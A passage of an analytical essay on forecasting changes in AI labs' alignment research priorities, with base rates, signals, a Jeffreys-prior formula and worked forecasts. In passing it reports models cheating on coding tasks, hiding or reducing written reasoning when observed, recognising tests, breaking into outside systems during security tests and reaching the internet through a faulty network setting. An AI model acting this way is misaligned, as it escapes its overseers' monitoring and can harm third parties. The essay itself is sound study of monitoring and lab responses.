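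Companies also stop projects for reasons unrelated to the science, such as cost or a change of strategy, and count those projects together with the failures. This makes the rate more useful here, because a forecast of whether a lab will drop a method has to cover both scientific and unrelated reasons, whatever explanation the lab later gives.

The closest equivalent for dated goals is the roadmap that the world's chipmakers used to publish together. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* projected that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at more than 11 gigahertz in 2010. Desktop processors on sale that year ran at less than 4, so one of the roadmap's headline numbers was too high by a factor of about three. Manufacturers did keep shrinking transistors, as the roadmap projected, but faster clocks produced too much heat, so they put several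 processor cores on one chip instead.

Labs' roadmaps also combine a direction that will probably last with numbers that may not. But companies in the chip industry had a stronger reason to keep to their roadmap's dates, because suppliers of machines and materials planned their own products around them. Anthropic can postpone a security project without disrupting other companies' production. A forecaster who judged a lab's goals by the chipmakers' record of steady miniaturisation would therefore expect too few changes, while one who looked only at clock speeds would expect too many. A single roadmap is too small a sample to show what rate of change to expect between the two.

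### Ranking the comparisons

The record of the labs' own teams, agendas and goals remains the best starting point. Reference classes from publication counts and other fields can fill gaps in that record or moderate an extreme estimate. The ranking below puts similarity to a lab's decision ahead of sample size, because a large sample of a different kind of event gives a precise estimate of the wrong rate.

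| Rank | Class | Best use | Likely error for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Shallow Review*, each missing entry checked by hand | Whether a named line of work survives a year | Too much change if used raw |
| 2 | Drug projects | Whether a method survives | Too much change for directions and teams |
| 3 | Alignment non-profits | Why whole strategies change, and how late the news comes | Too much change, because the famous cases are pivots |
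| 4 | Publication counts | Which way the field is drifting | Too little change, and too late |
| 5 | Chipmakers' roadmap | Whether a goal's direction outlasts its numbers | Too little change in dates, because the whole industry relied on them |
| 6 | Scientists' topic switching | Where researchers go next | Too little change |

The rates differ mainly because they measure different events. Drug projects and the labs' own methods both point to a yearly loss of roughly a third, while the labs' teams close at about half that rate. With no better evidence, a forecaster could start at 30 per cent a year for a method and should go lower for a broad direction. Averaging all six classes would be a mistake, since three have no yearly rate and the others measure the end of a project, a strategy or an entry on a list.

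## Signals that should raise or lower the estimate

A starting rate, such as 30 per cent a year for a method, is the same every month, but some news makes a change more likely. An event is a useful signal only if it happens more often before changes of priority than at other times. A security failure would be a poor signal if labs reported one every month and changed their priorities every three years. Cases in which a signal appeared and little changed therefore matter as much as the well-known cases in which a change followed. Some signals come from within a research team, such as negative results like those on SAEs or the departure of the team's leader, but most others come from outside it.

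### New abilities in the models

Chain-of-thought monitoring became a priority because of a change in how models were trained. Researchers could already prompt a model to reason step by step in 2022, but OpenAI trained o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Six months later, in March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks that a monitor with access only to its actions often missed. In April, Anthropic published a study of how often models omit the real reason for an answer from their written reasoning.

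In July 2025, ten months after o1-preview, researchers from all three labs signed a paper that called for more work on reading models' reasoning and warned that this reasoning might not stay readable. Google DeepMind announced its joint research with the UK AI Security Institute before the end of the year. None of the agendas compared earlier, the latest from August 2024, had listed reading a model's reasoning as a separate research direction.

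By 2026 the warning looked justified. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A lab may invest more in a method despite knowing its weaknesses, as OpenAI did with chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI had known since 2025 that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, has a section on expanding this monitoring. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), the new system should alert people within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour and needs 20 per cent more computing power. Business Standard's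 *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about whether the method would be effective.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that developers prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first test would be whether people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough.

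Anthropic responded to the same problem differently. Lindsey's interpretability team began monitoring models' internal activity for misalignment that the models do not put into words. Mathur reports that the company also now assesses how a major change to its algorithms would affect monitoring before using the change in training. Less readable reasoning should therefore raise the estimated chance that a lab changes its monitoring methods, but not the chance that it gives up monitoring.

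Models' ability to recognize tests, which is also new, led to much less change. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at this in 2025. This ability undermines fixed test sets at least as directly as missing text undermines chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI still put fixed tests first among its three approaches to measuring alignment in late 2026, and planned to make them more realistic and to cover longer interactions. It had no obvious replacement for fixed tests, which are the easiest way to check whether a known failure has returned in a new model.

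### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July and Anthropic's to 30 July. Both labs announced changes about a month later, and Anthropic then published two investigations.

| Lab | Response | Date | Days after disclosure |
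|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Slower development and wider monitoring | 18 August | 28 |
| Anthropic | New rules for testing and changes to training | 31 August | 32 |
| Anthropic | Alignment assessment of the break-ins | 9 September | 41 |
| Anthropic | Report on unintended actions in tests and internal use | 9 October | 71 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how quickly an investigation can grow. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. After finding a fourth break-in that this search had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to security. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search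 found no further cases as serious as the first four.

The investigations soon became prominent in the team's public work, and in late 2026 they were the first two of three featured items on the team's page, Anthropic's *Alignment*. The page's two headings, alignment training and evaluation and oversight, did not have to change to cover them, so a forecast of a new research direction would have been wrong.

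OpenAI's evaluations for its GPT-6.2 models test whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task and whether they carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Both behaviours resemble what happened in July, although OpenAI does not say it wrote these tests in response.

OpenAI's release process may have a larger effect. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company now uses "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe, and requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, accepting that this slows releases. OpenAI plans to make its auditor agents a core source of evidence for safety cases, so this should protect the researchers who build the agents from a sudden loss of support.

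Much of Anthropic's response to the cyber incidents was security work rather than alignment research. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes stronger isolation for tests, limits on outgoing network traffic and fewer accounts with access to model weights. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic reassigned went to security, reliability and privacy projects. A forecaster would have been wrong to count them as growth of the alignment team.

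Other changes had begun before the incidents. Anthropic's review of its faulty training environments, for example, dates from April. Anthropic paused some of the riskier training exercises while it added a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring, and that pause is more likely to have been a response to the break-ins. At Google DeepMind, agent control and monitorability had grown into one of the safety team's main areas by July 2026. The summer's incidents can't have created that work, though they may have made its funding easier to justify.

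A lab can't respond to an incident before discovering it, so forecasters should measure response time from the discovery, or from disclosure if they rely on public information. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026 but came to light in August, so measuring from the event would record seven months of inaction.

Some incidents lead only to a pause and repairs. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome also reports a new control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but it describes no new line of research. Serious incidents are therefore good predictors of investigations and new tests within about ten weeks, but not of changes in a lab's main research directions.

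### Decisions by top management

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow capability improvements so that safety work could keep up. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risks. He called one of his proposals part of a broader push to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment.

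Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking towards them. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

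Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

The effect on alignment research depends on how Anthropic divided the staff among the four kinds of project, which it has not disclosed. If "dozens" means 40 people and "over 100" means 110, and a quarter of these 150 joined the alignment group, the group would have gained 37 or 38 members. That would meet the one-quarter threshold for a change of resources only if the group previously had no more than about 150 people.

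The newcomers' backgrounds are a better guide to what they will do. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make its models better aligned. People from the teams that build those environments and prepare that data can start on this work at once, so the transfer should raise the estimated share of alignment training more than the share of theory or interpretability.

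Anthropic decided on the delay before the essay was published. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that on 26 October Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed a delay of "more than a month", so anyone who read the filing's risk factors knew five weeks before the headline. The article also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. That is a fair objection to using the delay as a forecast question, but staff moves should eventually be visible in the names on papers and team pages.

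Statements by lab leaders do not reliably change what teams do. The Superalignment team received far less computing power than OpenAI's leaders had promised. Amodei's September essay had no visible effect on Anthropic's products at first. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more models on 9 November, though these were presumably well advanced when the essay appeared. A chief executive's essay should raise the estimate a little, and the assignment of a named group of people to new work should raise it much more.

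### Outside demands

Regulation has had a clearer effect on what labs report than on what they study. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He sees the first as written for the law and the second as "for real", and worries that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously. The separate framework is not evidence that Anthropic reassigned any researchers.

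There is even less evidence about how lawsuits affect research priorities. Delaney and colleagues expected legal risk to discourage research on model organisms, but Anthropic continued it.

There is stronger evidence that outside evaluators have changed what a lab investigated. Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth break-in by a Claude agent while gathering material to share with METR, and only then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. METR had not yet investigated anything, so having to hand over a complete set of records was enough to expose a gap in Anthropic's own search. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the two organisations have since signed an agreement for an independent investigation.

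Both labs have also promised to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman backed the idea when Amodei proposed it in mid-September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which OpenAI's recent plans do not list as a direction, so a lab may bring in a kind of research without forming a team for it.

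Mowshowitz welcomes the programmes but thinks they fall short of the promise, because the labs have trade secrets to protect. It is too early to know whether the evaluators will change any research plans. A forecaster could check whether a lab's next agenda includes a problem that an evaluator raised first, since new reports alone would show only that the access had changed reporting.

Binding rules could have a larger effect. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training as well as commercial release if the risks are unacceptable. If a lab had to prove that it could monitor a model before training the next one, it would need monitoring research to keep training new models and would be much less likely to drop it.

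### Does AI-assisted research shorten the time between changes?

AI systems now do much of the labs' programming. Fudan University, summarising an Anthropic document, reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

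There is less evidence about alignment work in particular, but Anthropic's transcript search is a good example of a study that AI made possible. Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts by hand, at one minute each, would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, and nobody would have attempted it. Anthropic widened the search in August at the earliest and published the results on 9 September. The case does not show that using AI led the alignment team to change its priorities any sooner.

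Faster experiments should shorten the life of a method, because researchers learn sooner that it fails. The effect is smaller than the speed-up, since people still have to interpret results, persuade managers and wait for computing power. Suppose experiments take up half the time before a team drops a method, and AI makes them four times as fast. The total time shrinks to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 per cent of what it was, so a process that took a year would take seven and a half months. A 30 per cent yearly chance that the team drops the method then becomes 1 − 0.7^(1/0.625), or about 43 per cent.

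More frequent model releases would work in the same direction, because researchers would encounter new abilities more often. But cheap research labour also lets a team pursue several methods at once, where previously it would have had to drop one to try another. The dated changes in interpretability cannot settle the matter, because there are only three and Google DeepMind made both of its changes before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

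Anthropic's new waiting period may give alignment researchers a small advantage. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security researchers may use the model once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety, and much research on training could count as either safety or capabilities work. A forecaster should probably raise the rate for methods modestly because of AI assistance, and leave the rates for broad directions and teams unchanged.

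### Reasons given afterwards

Almost all the causes described here come from the labs' own accounts, and the labs choose what to publish and when. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the November delay. Yet in his September essay he gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier company to act as though it had happened to them. The two statements are compatible if he meant that no new incident at Anthropic had forced the decision, but someone who read only one of them would misjudge how much incidents matter.

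A lab's explanation also depends on its audience. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk and to the public in November as a safety measure. Both descriptions can be true. Tech Trenches notes that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A lab is unlikely to volunteer that it moved researchers because a project had become embarrassing or a manager wanted the staff.

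Checking dates offers some protection against such selection, because work that began before an event cannot be a response to it. For example, Anthropic completed its automated red-teaming system in October 2026, after the break-ins, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it had set the goal in February.

The signals of late 2026 also overlap. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to Amodei's first essay, which led to the promises about evaluators and to the November announcement about staff and training. A forecaster who raised an estimate separately for each of these events would count much of the same evidence four times.

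The lead times in the table run from the public signal to the public change, and most rest on one or two cases.

| Signal | Effect on the estimate | Typical lead time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models gain a new kind of ability | Raises the chance of a new method or direction | 6 to 10 months | Moderate: one well-dated case, but at several labs |
| Written reasoning becomes less informative | Raises the chance of new monitoring methods, not of an end to monitoring | Unclear | Weak: OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently |
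| A lab discloses a serious incident | Raises the chance of investigations and new tests; little effect on main directions | 4 to 10 weeks | Strong for investigations, weak for directions |
| A chief executive calls for more safety work | Raises the chance of staff transfers | About 11 weeks | Moderate: Anthropic moved people, but OpenAI broke an earlier pledge |
| A new law or the threat of lawsuits | Raises the chance of new reports more than of new research | Unclear | Weak |
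| Outside evaluators gain access | Slightly raises the chance of new investigations | Weeks to months | Weak: one clear case |
| A simpler method beats the team's own | Raises the chance that the team drops its method | About 1 month | Strong for SAEs, untested elsewhere |
| A team's leader leaves | Raises the chance that the team closes | Weeks, or no warning | Moderate: one OpenAI team survived two departures |
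| AI speeds up research | Probably raises the turnover of methods | Unclear | Weak |
| Release decisions depend on a method | Lowers the chance that the lab drops it | Unclear | Weak: OpenAI's safety cases are new |

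## Calculating the forecast and scoring it

A forecaster needs an initial estimate before using signals to raise or lower it. The labs' records are so short that one extra case can change a rate substantially, so the calculation has to account for the small number of observations.

### A rate from a few cases

Suppose a forecaster has watched several teams for a combined T years (three teams watched for two years each make six) and seen them change their priorities k times. The forecaster can estimate the yearly rate per team as (k + 0.5)/T. The added half comes from the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use as a starting assumption for a rate they know almost nothing about. Without it, the estimate would be k/T, which is zero if no team has changed yet and would imply that a change can never happen.

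The chance that a team makes at least one change in the next t years is then:

1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + 0.5)

If the yearly rate of change r were known, the chance of no change in t years would be e^(−rt). A short record of k changes in T years leaves many values of r possible. Under the Jeffreys prior, r follows a gamma distribution with shape k + 0.5 and rate parameter T. Averaging e^(−rt) over that distribution gives the chance of no change, (T/(T + t))^(k + 0.5). The chance of at least one change is 1 minus this value.

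In an invented example, three teams are watched for three years each, and each changes its priorities once. Then k = 3 and T = 9, so the rate is 3.5/9, or 0.39 changes a year. For the coming year t = 1, so the chance of a change is 1 − 0.9^3.5, or 31 per cent. Treating 0.39 as the exact rate would give 1 − e^(−0.39), or 32 per cent. The gap is wider over the next nine years, for which the formula gives 91 per cent and the exact rate 97 per cent, because the formula allows for the possibility that these teams happened to change unusually often.

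The formula assumes that changes happen independently and at the same rate for all the teams, and that this rate stays constant as a team or plan gets older. None of these assumptions is quite true of the labs, so the result needs adjusting by judgement.

### Question (a): another change at Anthropic's interpretability team

The question is whether Anthropic's interpretability team will publicly announce another change of its main priorities between 4 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, about 13 months. The closest reference class contains two interpretability teams, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's record covers 27 months, from its progress update of April 2024 to the safety team's summary of July 2026. Anthropic's covers 23 months, from the end of 2024 to 3 December 2026. The two records total 50 team-months.

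| Case | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's note on priorities, 2024 | No | It marks the start of the record |
| Google DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs, March 2025 | Only under the looser definition | A change of method, although SAEs were then the team's main goal |
| Google DeepMind adopts the pragmatic approach, December 2025 | Yes | The team replaced its main aim |
| Nanda's talk on that approach, December 2025 | No | The same change, announced again |
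| Google DeepMind's area becomes "language model interpretability", July 2026 | No | A new name |
| Anthropic's new priorities, December 2026 | Yes | The team demoted its long-term agenda |

With two changes in 50 months, the chance of an announcement in the next 13 is 1 − (50/63)^2.5, or 44 per cent. (T and t can be in months, as long as both are.)

That figure ignores the announcement lag. Both teams described changes made "over the past year", and Anthropic's team has just announced its decisions so far. If a new decision takes six months to become public, only decisions made in the first seven months can count, and the chance falls to 1 − (50/57)^2.5, or 28 per cent. With a lag of a full year, it would be 5 per cent. Six months is a judgement, chosen because a gradual change has no single starting date and a team may announce a new priority sooner than it admits to dropping an old one.

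The rate is also highly uncertain. With the six-month lag, its 80 per cent interval gives probabilities from 11 to 48 per cent.

Some signals suggest a higher probability of change. Models are changing quickly, AI is speeding up experiments, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, where some of these employees may introduce a new priority. Lindsey also wants work that is useful immediately or within 18 months, so some of the team's projects should end before the question closes.

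The reasons to lower the forecast seem stronger than the reasons to raise it. The team's three priorities are monitoring, tracing the causes of bad behaviour, and basic science, and much new work would fit under them. Lindsey's reasons for the change will probably still apply in a year. Doubtful cases also count as "no". The forecast for question (a) is therefore 20 per cent, with a reasonable range of 10 to 40.

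A different reference class supports a figure near the lower end of that range. Of the 20 research directions in the labs' older agendas, two were no longer visible after at least two years, or two losses in at least 40 direction-years. Three priorities over 13 months make 3.25 direction-years, so the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (40/43.25)^2.5, or 18 per cent. This class leaves out demotions and additions, but it includes quiet disappearances that would not count under question (a).

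The record of team closures, including Platformer's report that OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, also gives 18 per cent. The match is a coincidence and adds no support, because a closure is a different event.

The definition of change affects the result about as much as the choice of reference class does. Counting the March 2025 decision on SAEs as a third change raises it from 28 to 37 per cent with the six-month lag, and from 44 to 55 per cent without the lag.

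### Question (b): the five dated goals

The forecast is about whether each goal open on Anthropic's roadmap on 19 October 2026 will remain unchanged through the 30 days after its target date. It uses the record of the ten goals that Anthropic set before October. For each of these, the record counts the days from when Anthropic set the goal until it first changed or completed it, or until 19 October if it had done neither. The total is 1,529 goal-days, or about 4.2 goal-years.

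Three of the ten changed. Anthropic postponed the secure research environment in May, reworded the alignment goal in July and widened the security goal in October. The alignment goal drops out of the count after its first change, so its retirement in October does not count as another change.

The table applies the formula with k = 3, T = 1,529 days, and t equal to the number of days from 19 October to 30 days after each target date. For a different reference class, the table uses OpenAI's three dated targets. OpenAI met its target for an automated research intern, and its target for a fully automated researcher is still open. The four-year Superalignment target counts as dropped when the team closed. That makes one change in about 33 months.

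The looser definition also counts a goal as changed if Anthropic closed it on narrower terms than it originally set. This adds the red-teaming goal, whose reported test left out chemical weapons, and the data-retention goal, which led to no new goals. All figures except the days are percentage chances that the goal stays unchanged.

| Goal | Days | Anthropic's 2026 goals | OpenAI's targets | Looser definition | Forecast |
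|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 87 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 90 |
| Automated attack investigations | 104 | 79 | 86 | 70 | 80 |
| Monitoring of all internal AI development | 104 | 79 | 86 | 70 | 70 |
| Framework for the pace of AI development | 118 | 77 | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Broad improvement in security | 285 | 55 | 69 | 39 | 60 |

The forecasts in the last column differ from the formula's results for reasons specific to each goal. Both policy goals require only a document, and Anthropic changed none of the three February goals that required only a report, a set of proposals or a choice of projects. Anthropic can also meet the goal on the pace of AI development by explaining why it has no proposal.

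Anthropic's goal for attack investigations starts with only possible cyberattacks on some of its products, so the company could reasonably call a modest system a success. The monitoring goal is much harder because it requires Anthropic to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic has moved staff to monitoring, which should help, but it might still need to postpone or narrow such a large project.

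The security goal has the latest deadline, and Anthropic has already widened it once. Widening it again would count as a change, even if the work was going well. But Anthropic needs to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, so it can miss several without rewriting the goal. Mathur reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 internal security flaws, which suggests the work has plenty of support.

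The five forecasts average 78 per cent, so about four of the five goals should last unchanged. A reasonable range for that average is 60 to 90 per cent. An 80 per cent interval for Anthropic's rate of change gives each goal due on 1 January a 66 to 91 per cent chance of lasting unchanged, and the security goal a 33 to 77 per cent chance.

### Common errors and how to spot them

A forecaster who counts only the teams that changed their priorities will predict far more changes than occur. In the invented example, three changes in nine team-years gave a chance of 31 per cent. If the forecaster had overlooked seven similar teams that each kept their priorities for three years, the true T would be 30 and the chance 11 per cent. This mistake probably affects question (a), because both interpretability teams attracted attention partly by changing course, which is another reason to settle below 28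 per cent.

**Treating linked changes as independent** exaggerates the evidence. Google DeepMind's decisions of March and December 2025, for example, both came from the same team's doubts about its old approach, so they shouldn't count as two separate changes. The same mistake can spoil a forecast about several goals. Multiplying the five forecasts in the table gives a 27 per cent chance that all five last, but that is right only if the goals are independent. Anthropic tends to revise several at once, so probably either none will change or several will. A forecaster should count such clustered results as fewer cases.

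A constant hazard rate fits Anthropic's log poorly, because its 12 entries fall on just six days. The risk that a goal changes is close to zero on most days and much higher when somebody updates the page. It also rises near a deadline, as when Anthropic postponed the secure research environment with ten days to go. A forecaster can detect these patterns by recording how far each change came from a deadline or an update.

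Counting deadlines instead of days avoids the problem. Of the six goals that had come due by 19 October, four had not changed. For a proportion, the Jeffreys prior adds half a case to each outcome, which gives a 4.5/7, or 64 per cent, chance that a goal stays unchanged. That is well below the 79 per cent in the table for the goals due on 1 January, which is partly why the forecast on monitoring is lower.

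Forecasters can mistake a lab's silence about its priorities for a sign that they haven't changed. Anthropic's interpretability team published an update in October 2026 that contained only a technical note on the improved Jacobian lens, although by Lindsey's account the team had been shifting its priorities for most of a year. Old text can also make priorities look unchanged. After Anthropic retired its alignment goal, the last section of its roadmap still listed "measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things Anthropic expected to have achieved by the time AI could automate large research teams.

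This error shows up when a team dates a change to a period that the forecaster had recorded as stable. Ending each team's record at its last explicit statement about priorities is safer, so Google DeepMind's record ends in July 2026. Extending it to December would lower the first result for question (a) from 44 to 41 per cent. The lag also makes early silence uninformative. If announcements come six months after decisions, hearing nothing by the end of June 2027 would rule out only decisions made in December 2026.

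It is a mistake to count a reworded goal as kept. If the July rewording and the October widening did not count, Anthropic's record would show two changes instead of three. The chance that a goal due on 1 January lasts would rise from 79 to 86 per cent, and the chance for the security goal would rise from 55 to 67 per cent. The only way to catch this mistake is to save the exact wording on the first day and compare it with the wording on the last day.

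### The Brier score

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

Suppose Anthropic leaves the first four goals in the table unchanged and postpones the security goal. The forecasts of 90, 80, 70 and 90 per cent then score 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the 60 per cent forecast for the security goal scores 0.36. The average is 0.10. In this case, forecasting each goal separately works better than giving every goal 78 per cent, which would score 0.16, or 50 per cent, which would score 0.25.

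Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe. If a goal has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90 per cent has a worse expected score of 0.25.

The score does not adjust for question difficulty. A forecaster can get an excellent average by answering only questions whose answers are nearly certain, so two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a related problem at Metaculus, a forecasting website. On many questions, people could gain points however wrong they were, so guessing on a thousand questions earned more points than researching one. Metaculus introduced two leaderboards, one for accuracy relative to a baseline and one for accuracy relative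 to other forecasters.

Five goals at one company are too few to show skill. Forecasters should keep a record of every forecast, including the ones they later revise, and wait until they have several dozen results before they put much trust in their average score.

### Public forecasts about the labs' alignment work

Few public forecasts cover labs' alignment programmes, and most of those are about Superalignment: whether OpenAI would succeed, announce something or keep a leader. None is about whether a lab will change its research priorities. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its pragmatic approach on the forum LessWrong, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, was about the post's popularity, and put its chance of making the forum's top fifty for 2025 at 45 per cent.

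The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* set a deadline of 1 January 2027. The breakthrough had to be about as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. The market's creator admitted that this standard was subjective and promised not to bet. One trader expected OpenAI to report at least one advance that the company considered extremely important, but none as significant as the market required.

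Under a further clause, the market would settle as "no" if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first. The market closed as "no" on 17 May 2024, which fits the team's closure in mid-May, more than two and a half years before the deadline. Traders who had considered only the science had left out the risk that the team would close. At the 1.3 per cent monthly closure rate estimated for the labs' teams, a new team would have had roughly a 40 per cent chance of closing before such a deadline, whatever its research achieved.

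Other markets handled such events differently. A Manifold market on whether OpenAI and an outside alignment organisation would make a joint breakthrough by the end of 2024 was to be cancelled if the outside organisations merged, dissolved or restructured enough to make the question unclear. Forecasters with the same beliefs about research could therefore need very different prices on similar markets with different rules.

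Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a technical report on a model* would resolve "yes" only if OpenAI published a report, by the end of 2024, on a model designed mainly for alignment research, and the report included tests of how interpretable the model was. The market resolved "no". This is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI built the model it had planned, because it could have built the model and left those tests out of the report.

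*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) is the question with the most forecasters. It was posted on Metaculus on the day OpenAI launched the team, and asks whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment. In about September 2025, 215 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent, and Metaculus' later version of the page shows the same figure with 218 forecasters. If the answer is "no", that forecast will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but it would not have helped a job seeker judge how long the team would last.

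Two more markets, both on Manifold, cover what OpenAI will say about its ability to align a superintelligence safely. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* had a price of 23 per cent for an admission after 2027 that the company doesn't know how to do this. An admission counts even if OpenAI adds that it expects to succeed in a few more years. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* covers the opposite claim, which counts only if OpenAI's leaders agree that they are at least 95 per cent confident of it. OpenAI could easily avoid making either statement, so both outcomes depend on what it chooses to say as well as on its research.

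Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relies on the judgement of one outsider, a founder of MIRI. Traders still had to ask whether Yudkowsky's or OpenAI's idea of the core problems would count, and the market's creator answered that Yudkowsky's would. Traders also asked what would happen if Yudkowsky died, and the creator said the market would be cancelled.

The forecast closest to a change of priorities concerned Ilya Sutskever's role at OpenAI. In December 2023, after the failed attempt to remove Altman, Astral Codex Ten noted that prediction-market traders expected Sutskever to stay at the company but stop leading Superalignment. Its author found this puzzling. People familiar with the team later said that Sutskever had played no part in directing it since November. The traders had picked up a real sign of trouble five months before the team closed.

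Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* gave a 50 per cent chance for 2026 at one point and 64 per cent in about September 2025. The 2026 part of the question later resolved "yes", so the 64 per cent forecast scores 0.13 and the 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety teams in 2026, so the answer must have depended on another company or on a narrow definition of a safety team. Even after that result, forecasters gave only a 28 per cent chance for 2030.

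Questions about why a lab changed its priorities are even harder to write. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on the reasons for Altman's firing in which people added so many overlapping answers that the prices meant little. A better version offered a fixed set of separate answers and let the creator divide the credit among them. A market on the reasons for an alignment team's next change could do the same, with separate answers for negative results, changes in the models and new demands from the company.
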